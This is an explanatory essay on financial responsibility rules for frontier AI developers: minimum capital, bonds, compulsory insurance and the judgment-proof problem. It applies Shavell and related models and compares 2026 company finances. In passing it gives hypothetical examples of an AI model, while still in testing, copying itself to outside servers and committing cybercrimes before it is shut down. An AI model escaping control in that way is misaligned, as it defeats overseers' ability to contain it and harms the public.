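# Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers

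## The problem of a wrongdoer who cannot pay, and the tools proposed

A financial responsibility requirement makes a party show that it can pay up to a stated amount before it may carry on an activity. A familiar example is car insurance, which nearly every US state requires owners to carry for the harm they may do to others. Governments apply similar rules to oil tankers, mines, oil wells, nuclear reactors and rocket launches. Several legal scholars now want to extend them to frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

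The case for these rules starts from liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Liability compensates victims after an accident, but it also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. A company that expects to pay for its accidents will keep adding precautions as long as each costs less than the damages it expects to save. If damages equal the harm, the precautions worth taking for the company are also the ones worth taking for society. This assumes that the company can pay. A company that cannot pay in full the damages a court could order is judgment-proof, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

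### How a shortage of assets weakens liability

Suppose a small company with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000 a year. A company with several million dollars would expect to pay all of that itself. The small company can pay at most $100,000, even if a court orders it to pay the full million, so it expects to pay only 1% of $100,000, or $1,000 a year. The victims bear the other $9,000 of expected harm.

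Now suppose a precaution costing $800 a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would reduce the expected harm to the victims and the company together by $5,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But it would save the company only $500, so a company that looks only at its own money will not buy it. The company may also stay in a business that nobody should be running. If the business earns $4,000 a year, its owners come out $3,000 ahead after the payment they expect to make, while their victims lose $9,000. Economists call the first problem one of care level, meaning how carefully a party carries out an activity, and the second one of activity level, meaning how much of the activity it undertakes.

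In *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), a law review comment, J. S. Summers analysed how an injurer's inability to pay affects care. His model has no liability insurance and assumes that injurers are risk-neutral, meaning that only average outcomes matter to them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, built the more general model that later writers use, which includes insurance and separates care from activity. In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible, which is where one more dollar of care cuts expected harm by one dollar. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any harm it causes, but owns less than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It spends less on care because each reduction in *p* saves it that fraction of *y* rather than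 of the larger *L*. Shavell proves that care rises with assets, and that a party with few enough assets takes no care.

Strict liability, the rule assumed so far, makes a company pay for whatever harm it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than due care. If the $800 precaution meets the standard of due care, buying it frees the company from liability under negligence. The precaution then saves the company $1,000 a year in expected liability rather than $500, so the company buys it. A company with assets of $50,000 still would not, because its total expected liability would be only $500 a year. Negligence therefore reduces the problem of too little care but doesn't eliminate it. It also gives companies no reason to limit how much of the risky activity they do, because a careful company pays nothing for the accidents it still causes.

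That advantage also depends on knowing what counts as due care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that norms of reasonable safety practice for AI are still emerging. The law professor Ryan Calo, whom the article cites, still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing, much as it has in computer security.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A policy covering the full $1,000,000 would cost at least $10,000 a year but save the owners an expected payment of only $1,000, so the other $9,000 would go toward protecting strangers. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 faces a possible judgment of $100,000, and seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses the party would never have borne. A risk-averse party may still buy full cover if its assets are close enough to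 the possible harm, but a risk-neutral party never will. This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies it to AI, though Trout works for a company that insures AI.

*Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment‐Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2008) narrows Summers' phrase "disappearing defendant" to injurers who escape some share of their liability, for instance because victims cannot find them. It treats lack of assets separately, as a ceiling on what the injurer pays. A company that victims catch one time in ten still saves something by making its accidents smaller, but a company with $100,000 saves nothing by shrinking a million-dollar accident to a half-million-dollar one, because it loses everything either way. Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance can solve only the problem of the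 ceiling. For example, a large insurance policy on an AI developer will pay nothing for a cyberattack that nobody can trace to the developer's model.

### Deterring harm and compensating victims

Rules that require a company to prove it can pay for harm it causes serve two goals, and people who argue about them often switch between the two. One goal is deterrence, which means getting the company to be more careful or to do less of a dangerous activity. The other is compensating the people it hurts. The discussion below is mainly about deterrence.

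Some tools compensate victims without deterring carelessness, or the reverse. If a public fund paid the missing $900,000 in the example, victims would recover everything, but the company would still expect to pay only $1,000 a year and would still skip the precaution. Shavell notes that victims could also insure themselves, as drivers do against being hit by someone without insurance. That pays for the injury but gives the other driver no reason to slow down. The threat of prison may deter reckless managers even when their company has no more money to lose, but it doesn't compensate victims.

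A requirement meant to ensure that victims are paid can make a company less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The policy would make far more money available to victims of a serious accident. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the premium will not reflect the training, and the utility may train them worse than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. This is moral hazard, a weaker motive to avoid a loss because someone else will bear it. Whether a requirement has this effect depends largely on whose money is at stake and who is watching the company.

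### The four tools

A minimum asset requirement is a financial responsibility requirement that a party can meet only with its own assets or capital. The owners' money is at stake, so they have a reason to watch the company, and the regulator only has to check that the assets exist. The money stays in the business until a court judgment takes it, rather than being set aside for victims. The obvious drawback is that the rule shuts out parties with few assets. Shavell (2005) observes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that some of these parties ought to be allowed in.

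With a posted bond, the company deposits cash or securities with a public body, which returns them once the company has met its obligation, such as cleaning up a mine, and keeps them if the company fails to do so. A surety bond replaces the deposit with a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay if the company fails to meet an obligation. The surety can then recover the money from the company. It does not intend to bear the loss, so it checks carefully whether the company could repay it and may ask for collateral.

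Compulsory liability insurance requires a company to hold insurance that pays third parties it harms. The insurer pays the damages the company owes, up to the policy limit, unless an exclusion removes that kind of loss from cover. Because its own money is at stake, the insurer has a reason to watch the company and charge it more for taking risks. As Trout explains, the premium brings the expected loss forward and spreads it over time, so a company that could never pay for a disaster still pays every year for the chance of one. In the example, a fairly priced policy for the full $1 million costs $10,000 a year, and the $800 precaution would reduce that price by $5,000 if the insurer can see that the company has taken it.

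Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs, and that money pays for losses. The principal is held in a separate account and earns the investors interest, part of which the company seeking protection pays. Investors assess the risk mostly when they buy, so any pressure on the company comes through the interest rate they demand. The bond can pay out as soon as the defined event happens, and the contract can be written so that no finding of fault is needed. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI risks too extreme for ordinary insurance.

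Shavell's list of remedies also includes making a parent company or an employer liable for harm the injurer causes, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and a ban on liability insurance. The Soviet Union had such a ban, apparently out of fear that insured people would be careless. Regulation is the most important alternative, since a regulator can order the company to buy the $800 precaution. But it does not solve the activity problem, because a company that follows every safety rule still does not pay for the expected harm that remains, and so it may carry on a business that is not worth its risks.

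### A requirement to hold cover is not a cap

Statutes about dangerous industries contain two kinds of dollar amount that are easy to confuse. A liability cap is a statutory maximum on the damages a party can owe, whatever harm it caused. A financial responsibility requirement sets a minimum that the party must be able to pay, and by itself does not limit liability above that sum. Weil (2026), who favours compulsory insurance for frontier developers, says explicitly in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an insured developer would have no legal immunity and would remain fully liable.

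The table shows how much victims of the same $1,000,000 accident would collect from two companies if the cap and the required insurance are both $500,000. It leaves out the cost of premiums.

| Rule | Company owning $100,000 | Company owning $2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cap only | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Required insurance only | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | $500,000 | $500,000 |

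The cap makes no difference to the small company, which could not have paid that much anyway. Trout calls insolvency a *de facto* limit on liability, and a statutory cap in effect grants the same limit to a company rich enough to pay. The insurance requirement multiplies what the small company's victims can collect and does not change what the large company owes.

Lawmakers can combine a liability cap with compulsory insurance, and nuclear law is the standard example. If the cap equals the required cover, the insurer knows its maximum loss, victims know there is money to compensate them, and the company's own assets are protected. But this weakens deterrence. At a 1% annual chance of an accident, the expected cost to either company in the table and its insurer combined is at most $5,000 a year, half the expected harm. Setting the cap well above the required cover gives a company more reason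 to prevent accidents, if it has the money to pay for harm between the two amounts. The effect of a bill requiring developers to carry $1 billion of insurance therefore depends partly on whether they are liable for harm above that amount.

### Harm from frontier AI, and what bankruptcy does to it

The harms at issue are large, sudden and rare. At the smaller end, Trout sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than $100 million and gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help is at the larger end. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and suggests that a virus spread with AI could be more destructive. A developer with $1 trillion available could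 pay one-sixteenth of that bill, a smaller share than the company in the example could pay of its own.

Many of the people hurt in such events would have no dealings with the developer. Weil argues that customer demand therefore cannot be relied on to make AI safe, whereas it can for household appliances, because the buyer of an appliance is usually the person at risk. Safety then depends more on liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has preferred existing liability law to new safety rules for AI, but that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay. Requiring developers to hold money or insurance can only help pay for harm for which the law holds them liable.

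Developers know that they could owe more in damages than they can pay. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed there that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

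Those investors would not have to make up the difference. With rare exceptions, shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they put in, however rich they are, but there is no such limit on what they can gain if the risky project succeeds. In bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral are usually paid first, and accident victims share the remainder with the other unsecured creditors. That remainder may be much less than the company was worth a week earlier, because investors value a young AI company mainly on its expected profits, and a catastrophe can wipe out those expectations in a day. Deterrence therefore depends on what the company would fetch in liquidation, and Weil argues that judgments above that value "deter nothing".

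## Minimum assets or compulsory insurance: the economic theory

A government can require a company to own a minimum amount of money, or let it make up any shortfall with insurance. Shavell compared the two rules in 2005 and found that the choice depends largely on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is.

### Social cost and private cost

The people in Shavell's model differ in their assets and in what they would gain from a risky activity. Each decides whether to take part and how careful to be. As in Shavell's 1986 model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *y* is the person's assets. The harm is now written *h*, and *g* is the person's gain from taking part.

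If a person takes part, the cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and a person ought to take part only if *g* is at least the minimum of this sum. But the person expects to pay only *x + p(x)min(y, h)*, where min(y, h) is the smaller of the assets and the harm.

Someone who owns at least *h* therefore faces the same costs as society and makes both decisions correctly, while anyone who owns less is judgment-proof. The government can see what people own and knows the harm and how care affects the risk, but it cannot see how much any particular person gains or how much care they take. If it could see care, it could order people to take enough.

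### What an asset requirement can do

A minimum asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from an activity. It can do good only by keeping those people out. People above the minimum have no more to lose than they did without it, so it doesn't make them more careful. If an accident would do $100,000 of harm, a person with $60,000 has $60,000 at stake whether the minimum is $50,000 or zero.

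A minimum asset requirement first excludes the people with the fewest assets, who take the least care and have the least reason to consider the harm when deciding whether to take part. But it also excludes some people whose activity is worth its risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $100,000 of harm, regardless of how much care is taken. A person with $40,000 creates $10,000 of expected harm but expects to pay only $4,000. Requiring more than $40,000 in assets would save society $4,000 if this person would gain $6,000 from the activity, but cost society $2,000 if they would gain $12,000. The government cannot observe these gains, so it has to weigh the two effects across everyone the requirement would exclude.

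Shavell proves that a minimum asset requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. People who own nothing have nothing to lose, so they always take part and take no care. If even they do more good than harm on average, there is no case for excluding anyone.

The best floor is also always lower than the harm. In the example above, people who own $99,000 expect to pay $9,900 against an expected harm of $10,000. They take part wrongly only if their gain lies between those two amounts, and then society loses at most $100. A floor of $100,000 would leave nobody judgment-proof, but it would also exclude everyone with $99,000 whose gain is well above $10,000, and society benefits when those people take part. Lowering the floor slightly therefore gains far more than it loses.

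### Insurance when the insurer can see care

Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a party make up a shortage of assets with insurance. If *z* is the required amount, *c* the cover and *π* the premium, a party may take part when *y − π + c* is at least *z*. The premium is subtracted because money paid to an insurer is no longer available to victims. Shavell assumes that premiums are fair, meaning that they equal the insurer's expected payout, and that insurers have no administrative costs. Even at a fair price, parties buy no more cover than the law requires, for the same reason that a risk-neutral, judgment-proof party buys none voluntarily.

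If the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, it charges careful ones less. A customer required to buy cover of *z* then behaves like someone with assets of *z*, choosing the spending on care, *x*, that minimizes *x + p(x)z*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. Take a person with $100,000 who might cause $1,000,000 of harm. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover, the same improvement takes $500 off the premium. An asset requirement does not give anyone this extra incentive to be careful.

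When insurers can observe how much care people take, the best insurance requirement beats the best pure asset requirement. A numerical example shows why. Suppose the harm is $1 million, the best asset floor is $10,000, and cover costs 1% of the amount insured. If the floor is replaced by a requirement that assets and cover together total at least $1 million, a person needs $10,000 to buy $1 million of cover, so the same people as before are too poor to take part. Nothing changes for people with more than $1 million. Everyone who owns between $10,000 and $1 million now bears costs based on $1 million instead of on their own smaller assets, so they take more care, and fewer of them take part when they shouldn't.

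The law should not always require cover for the full harm. Some people gain more from an activity than the harm they can be expected to cause, but cannot afford the premium for full cover. A driver, for instance, may value driving highly but lack the money for insurance. If there are enough such people, a low minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance for the full harm. Requiring cover above the harm is always a mistake, because it makes people spend too much on care and excludes more of them from the activity.

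### How insurance can reduce care

If the insurer cannot observe how careful policyholders are, people who are required to buy insurance take less care than they did without it. This is partly ordinary moral hazard. A person with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 could lose the full $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with an $80,000 policy.

Ordinary moral hazard disappears when the accident would bankrupt the person even with insurance. Suppose a person with $200,000 in assets faces a liability of $1,000,000 and has a policy that covers $500,000. The person loses everything with or without the policy. But paying a premium of $30,000 leaves the person with only $170,000 to lose, and so the person takes less care. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. Both kinds of moral hazard appear in the cost that an insured person still faces after paying the premium,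 *x + p(x)min(y − π, h − c)*. Cover reduces *h − c*, the part of the harm that the policy leaves unpaid, and the premium reduces *y − π*, the assets that remain.

An insurer that cannot watch its customers may still be able to investigate after an accident. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), points out that a policy can deny payment if the customer failed to take a stipulated precaution, and that this works about as well as watching customers who can pay for the harm. It can also work for a customer who cannot pay. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $20,000 has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $1,000 safety device would reduce the chance to 7%. The device is worth $3,000 to society but only $600 to this person, who does not buy it. Full cover with no checks would leave no reason to be careful. But if the insurer charged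 $7,000, the fair price for a customer with the device, and paid only if the device was in place, a customer without it would have a 10% chance of losing the remaining $13,000. That expected loss of $1,300 is more than the price of the device, so the customer would buy it. The threat weakens as the customer's assets shrink, however, and whenever the insurer refuses to pay, victims lose the cover.

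Even when an insurer learns nothing about how much care its customers take, its premium makes them pay for the harm they can be expected to cause, so fewer of them take part in the activity when it isn't worthwhile. Compulsory insurance then improves decisions about whether to take part but reduces care, and Shavell uses two examples to show that either effect can be larger.

In one of them, the harm is 100 and its probability is 0.1 whatever anyone does, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. Only people who would gain 15 should take part. Under an asset floor, a person who owns *y* expects to pay 0.1*y*, so people who would gain 5 will take part if they own less than 50. The best floor is therefore 50. It keeps out everyone who shouldn't take part, but it also keeps out people who would gain 15 and own less than 50.

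Suppose the law requires a person's assets and cover to total 100. Someone who owns 20 has to buy about 88.9 of cover for a premium of about 8.9, which leaves 11.1 in assets. The expected loss of those assets is 1.1, so the total cost is 10, equal to the expected harm. The same holds for everyone who buys cover. People who gain 5 stay out, and those who gain 15 take part if they own at least 10, the price of full cover. With insurance, everyone who owns between 10 and 50 and ought to take part can do so. Insurance has no drawback here because care makes no difference, so it doesn't matter if insured people take less of it.

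In the counterexample, the harm is again 100, but spending 2.49 on care reduces its probability from 0.15 to 0.1, and so the expected harm from 15 to 10. People own either 20 or 50 and gain either 5 or 13 from taking part, in equal proportions. Those who gain 13 should take part and take care, because the total cost to society is then 12.49. An asset floor of 50 works well. Care saves people who own 50 an expected 2.50, slightly more than it costs, so they take care, and only those who gain 13 take part.

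No insurance requirement does as well. People who own 20 never take care, because it would save them at most 1. The requirement has to exceed about 86.7 to keep out those of them who would gain 13 by taking part. But then people who own 50 have to buy cover too, and the premium leaves them with less than 46.4 to lose. Care now saves them less than 2.32, so they stop taking it. Their expected cost without care is also above 13, so nobody takes part.

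The counterexample depends on a margin of 0.01 between the cost of care and the savings from it. It proves that an asset requirement can be better than insurance when insurers cannot observe care, but studies of real requirements are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Companies, customers and lenders

Unlike a driver's gains, a company's gains are money, so it may be able to borrow against them to pay a premium. If it can, a company whose profits would exceed the expected harm can afford full cover, and the premium does not wrongly keep it out of business. Shavell concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for companies if insurers can observe how much care the companies take. If insurers cannot, an asset requirement may still be better.

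Minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance both tend to be undesirable when a company's likely victims are its own customers, because customer demand already pushes the company towards safety, as it does for household appliances. This argument is weaker if customers cannot judge the danger.

If companies can raise capital to meet a higher minimum asset requirement, the requirement excludes fewer of them. Shavell therefore thinks the best minimum is higher for companies than for people with fixed assets, though it would still tend to be below the harm a company could cause, because raising capital is costly.

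The result that an asset requirement cannot make anyone more careful also changes when a company can raise capital. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a company whose owner chooses how much of her own money to invest in it. Her care depends on the gap between what she keeps in a year without an accident and what she keeps after one. A minimum equity requirement makes her invest more of her own money, which widens the gap, so she takes more care.

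Pitchford mainly studied a policy that seems similar, which is to make lenders pay the damages a company cannot. A lender that might have to pay victims charges more for its loan. The owner then keeps less in a year without an accident, so she has less to lose and takes less care. Accidents can become more frequent even as victims collect more. Premium-related moral hazard is the same effect, with an insurance premium in place of the interest. Pitchford found that partial lender liability is as efficient as an equivalent minimum equity requirement, and better than making the lender pay either everything or nothing.

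*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) gives a numerical version. A taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, the licence to run a cab, and will earn $200 with it. The owner can cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10% with $18 worth of effort. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worth making. If victims are paid before the lender, the lender asks for $333 back, the owner has only $167 to lose, and the effort saves $16.70. If the lender must also pay whatever the victims cannot collect from the owner, it asks for $389, and the effort saves only $11.10. The owner does not make the effort in either of these last two cases.

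If lenders always came first, an owner who can choose how much to borrow would borrow $500 against the medallion and the future earnings together, spend or hide the extra $200, and leave nothing for victims to collect. Che and Spier describe New York taxi owners in the 1990s who borrowed so heavily against their medallions, worth about $275,000 each, that injured pedestrians found little left to seize. Some large fleets also split themselves into companies that owned two or three medallions each. Che and Spier would let lenders come first only for what the business needs, here $300, and put them behind victims for the rest. An asset requirement needs a similar limit, because if it counts a medallion at its full price, a taxi owner can satisfy it with property that victims will never reach. Partial insurance does not remove the problem, because a company can still borrow against the assets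 that victims would need for losses the policy doesn't cover.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, dispute how general Pitchford's warning is, because Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If a lender could find an owner rich enough to cover the accident, or the law allowed only such owners, victims could be sure of payment without the company taking any less care. In their own model, a lender that can see both the company's profits and its precautions should bear full liability, because it will then insist on the right precautions. If it cannot see one of these, partial liability is usually better. They also suggest requiring the lender, which has more money, to carry the insurance.

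Lewis and Sappington's comment on *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (2001) revisited Pitchford's finding, and Che and Spier report that some of the main results do not hold once lenders have more ways to control the company. In reply, Pitchford (2001) wrote that the perverse effect is milder when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power. These findings fit with Shavell's result about insurers. Making another party pay increases care if that party can monitor and control the company's behavior, but may reduce care if it can only charge a higher price.

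### When care makes accidents smaller

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely but not less severe. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) instead assumes that the probability *p* is fixed and care reduces the harm, now written *h(x)*. Many precautions against an AI disaster would work this way. For example, if a model escapes to outside servers, quick detection limits the damage but doesn't make the escape less likely.

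In this model, a judgment-proof party takes no care at all, rather than slightly too little. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would reduce the harm to $200 million. The precaution would prevent $8 million a year in expected harm. If the company has $250 million in assets, it could pay for the smaller accident in full. But it would still skip the precaution, because being careful would cost it $3 million a year ($1 million plus 1% of $200 million), while being careless would cost it $2.5 million (1% of its assets).

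A company takes care only if its assets are at least *h(x) + x/p*, where *x* is the best level of spending on care, *h(x)* is the harm an accident would still cause at that level, and *p* is the probability of an accident. Here *x* is $1 million, *h(x)* is $200 million and *p* is 1%, so the threshold is $300 million, and a company with $299 million takes no more care than a company with nothing.

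Shavell's argument for a floor below the harm therefore no longer works, because companies just below the $300 million threshold do not take close to the right amount of care. Kim and Koh show that the best floor can be higher than the $200 million of harm that a careful company would cause. It can even be the full $300 million, which shuts out every company that would be careless. A $300 million floor is best if a careless company's expected harm, $10 million a year here, is at least as large as the average gain of the companies at the threshold that would take part.

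Kim and Koh also find that letting parties meet the requirement with insurance raises welfare whenever some asset floor is worth having, and that the required amount should never be lower than under a pure asset rule. But they assume away moral hazard by using an unrealistic insurance policy. It pays a fixed sum after an accident and leaves whatever remains after paying victims to the insured party, who therefore gains by limiting the damage. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the insured party owes, so a company with full cover would gain nothing by limiting the damage unless its insurer could see its precautions and charge less for them.

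### An invented frontier developer

Suppose a frontier developer has $30 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. These numbers are invented. The expected harm is $200 million a year, and the developer expects to pay $30 million of it, or 15%. If a law requires the developer to have $50 billion in assets and insurance combined, it expects to pay $50 million a year in premiums and liability, or 25%.

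The table shows how this affects a precaution that would halve the probability of the disaster. Such a precaution is worth $100 million a year to society.

| What stands behind the developer | Expected payment per year | What the precaution saves the developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn of its own | $30m | $15m |
| $30bn of its own and $20bn of cover, insurer sees care | $50m | $25m |
| $30bn of its own and $20bn of cover, insurer cannot see care | $50m | just under $15m |
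| $50bn of its own | $50m | $25m |

The requirement helps, but not much. If the precaution cost $60 million a year, it would be well worth the money to society, but the developer would not buy it in any of the four cases.

Premium-related moral hazard hardly matters here. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $20 million a year, less than 0.1% of the developer's assets, and even ten times that premium would be under 1%. Ordinary moral hazard is a greater danger because it affects smaller accidents. An uninsured developer would pay for all of a $10 billion accident, but a developer with a $20 billion policy that pays from the first dollar would pay nothing. If the insurer could not observe how careful the developer was, the developer would then have no financial reason to prevent that accident. The law could avoid this by requiring that the policy pay only after the developer has spent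 its own $30 billion on damages.

Raising a developer's stake from 15% to 25% of the potential harm may do nothing to encourage precautions that limit damage. Suppose that spending $10 million a year would reduce a disaster's harm from $200 billion to $60 billion. By Kim and Koh's formula, the developer would need $70 billion at stake before it found this worthwhile. With $50 billion at stake, it would go bankrupt even in the $60 billion disaster, so the spending would not reduce its losses.

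Some of the assumptions in Shavell's model suit a frontier developer well. Many victims of a large AI disaster would be strangers to the company rather than its customers. The developer's gains are monetary, and if investors will advance capital against them, a fair premium would not drive out a developer whose profits exceed its expected harm. Shavell treats care as effort, but a developer's precautions cost money that victims could otherwise collect after an accident. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt, but if the probability of an accident is 0.1%, the discount is only a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

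The model's assumptions about knowledge fit frontier AI badly. The government in the model knows the size of the harm and how care changes its probability, and insurers know enough to charge a fair price. But there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the harm or the effect of care, and the harm could be anything from a few million dollars to trillions. A regulator can use the theory to predict the direction of a higher requirement's effects, but not to choose between requiring $50 billion and $100 billion. It is also disputed whether insurers could observe how much care an AI company takes. Shavell assumes strict liability, whereas the liability of AI developers is still unsettled. He adds that a negligence rule would not change the general character of the results.

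The $30 billion figure is also a weak point. It understates what the owners could lose, because they would also lose future profits if a disaster ended the business, and Shavell notes that a party takes more care when its profits are at risk along with its assets. But it may far overstate what victims could collect, since a disaster can wipe out those expected profits and lenders with collateral are paid first. An asset requirement for such a company would have to count only what would be left for victims.

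## What frontier AI developers could pay in 2026, and what insurers will cover

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than four times what the invented developer had. If Anthropic faced the same 0.1% annual chance of a $200 billion disaster, it would expect to pay for about 66% of the harm, compared with 15% for the invented developer. It would also have a reason to spend $10 million a year on limiting that disaster to $60 billion, which the invented developer did not have. Both results assume that the money would still be available to victims after the disaster.

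### What the developers have

Most of Anthropic's money came from investors. It has raised $141 billion and spent little of it. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to CNBC figures that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. It also reported a $104 billion net loss for those months, but most of that was an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of what it owed on them rose with its valuation. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was only $693 million.

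Anthropic has also promised to buy computing power worth roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or $441 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Either sum is more than three times the company's $131 billion in cash. A bankrupt Anthropic could abandon the contracts, but its suppliers would then claim damages and share what was left with the victims. Suppose the cash was untouched, no creditor held collateral, and Anthropic owed victims $200 billion and suppliers $300 billion. Each creditor would receive about 26 cents on the dollar, so victims would collect about $52 billion.

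Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are richer, and much of their profit comes from advertising and software that customers would still buy if a government shut down one of their AI models, so they could pay some damages out of later earnings. The table uses their annual reports for 2024 (Microsoft's is for the year to June 2025), and all three have since spent heavily on data centres.

OpenAI's finances are less public because its stock market listing is not expected until 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The company announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, some of which will be paid later or only if conditions are met. SpaceX bought xAI that month and listed its shares in June. SpaceX will not automatically owe xAI's debts if it keeps xAI as a separate subsidiary.

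| Developer | Resources | $20bn loss | $200bn loss | $2tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net assets $325bn, yearly revenue $350bn | Could pay | Probably, over time | Could not pay in full |
| Microsoft | Net assets $343bn, yearly revenue $282bn | Could pay | Probably, over time | Could not pay in full |
| Meta | Net assets $183bn, yearly revenue $165bn | Could pay | Doubtful | Could not pay in full |
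| Anthropic | Cash $131bn, nine-month revenue $33bn | Could pay if it stays in business | About 66% from cash at most | About 7% from cash at most |
| OpenAI | $110bn of investment announced in 2026 | Probably | Doubtful | Could not pay in full |
| xAI | Depends on SpaceX | Depends on SpaceX | Doubtful | Could not pay in full |

Past disasters help show how large the three amounts are. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and that of the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at some tens of billions. A $20 billion loss is therefore within the range of past computer failures. A loss of several trillion dollars would be closer to the cost of a pandemic.

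### Why a valuation may not help victims

The table leaves out investors' valuations of the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, up from $183 billion the previous December. A company worth that much should easily be able to sell new shares to pay a judgment, unless the disaster has also wiped out its expected profits. Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customer trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

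To pay a $200 billion judgment, Anthropic would need $69 billion more than it has in cash. New investors would supply it only if they expected the business to be worth more than that once the judgment was paid. They might well expect that if a customer's misuse had caused the disaster and the models were still selling, but probably not if governments had ordered the models offline. Trout likewise says that OpenAI's backers might respond to a large liability by investing more or by rushing to sell.

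### Trout's $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial cover that any company can assemble, not as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several.

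Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion liability. He thought it would probably bankrupt many of the startups, including Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic might be able to raise the money, although it was then valued at only about $60 billion. OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout considered xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. But Musk would not normally have to pay as a shareholder, so his fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

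Those figures are badly out of date. A $20 billion liability would take about 15% of Anthropic's cash, and OpenAI could probably pay too. The main danger for either company is that the accident would also stop its revenue while it still had to pay for computing power. Smaller startups may still be unable to pay.

Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the main reason frontier developers take too little care, so insurance could do more good by addressing other causes. This surprised him because he and Weil had both argued the opposite. The newer figures strengthen his conclusion for a $20 billion loss. Most of the developers in the table might still be unable to pay for a $200 billion loss in full, but insurance of the size Trout considers would do little to change that. Adding a $20 billion policy to Anthropic's $131 billion would raise the share of the loss it could pay from about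 66% to 76%.

### Would more cash slow a race?

Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. In his view, these founders care about far more than the money they could lose. They believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win an enormous market and perhaps decide humanity's future. Work on preventing rare catastrophes does little to help a company win that race.

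Anthropic's filing fits this view. The company holds more than six times Trout's $20 billion, yet by Mowshowitz's account it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. It also warned that delaying a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. This doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if it had less money.

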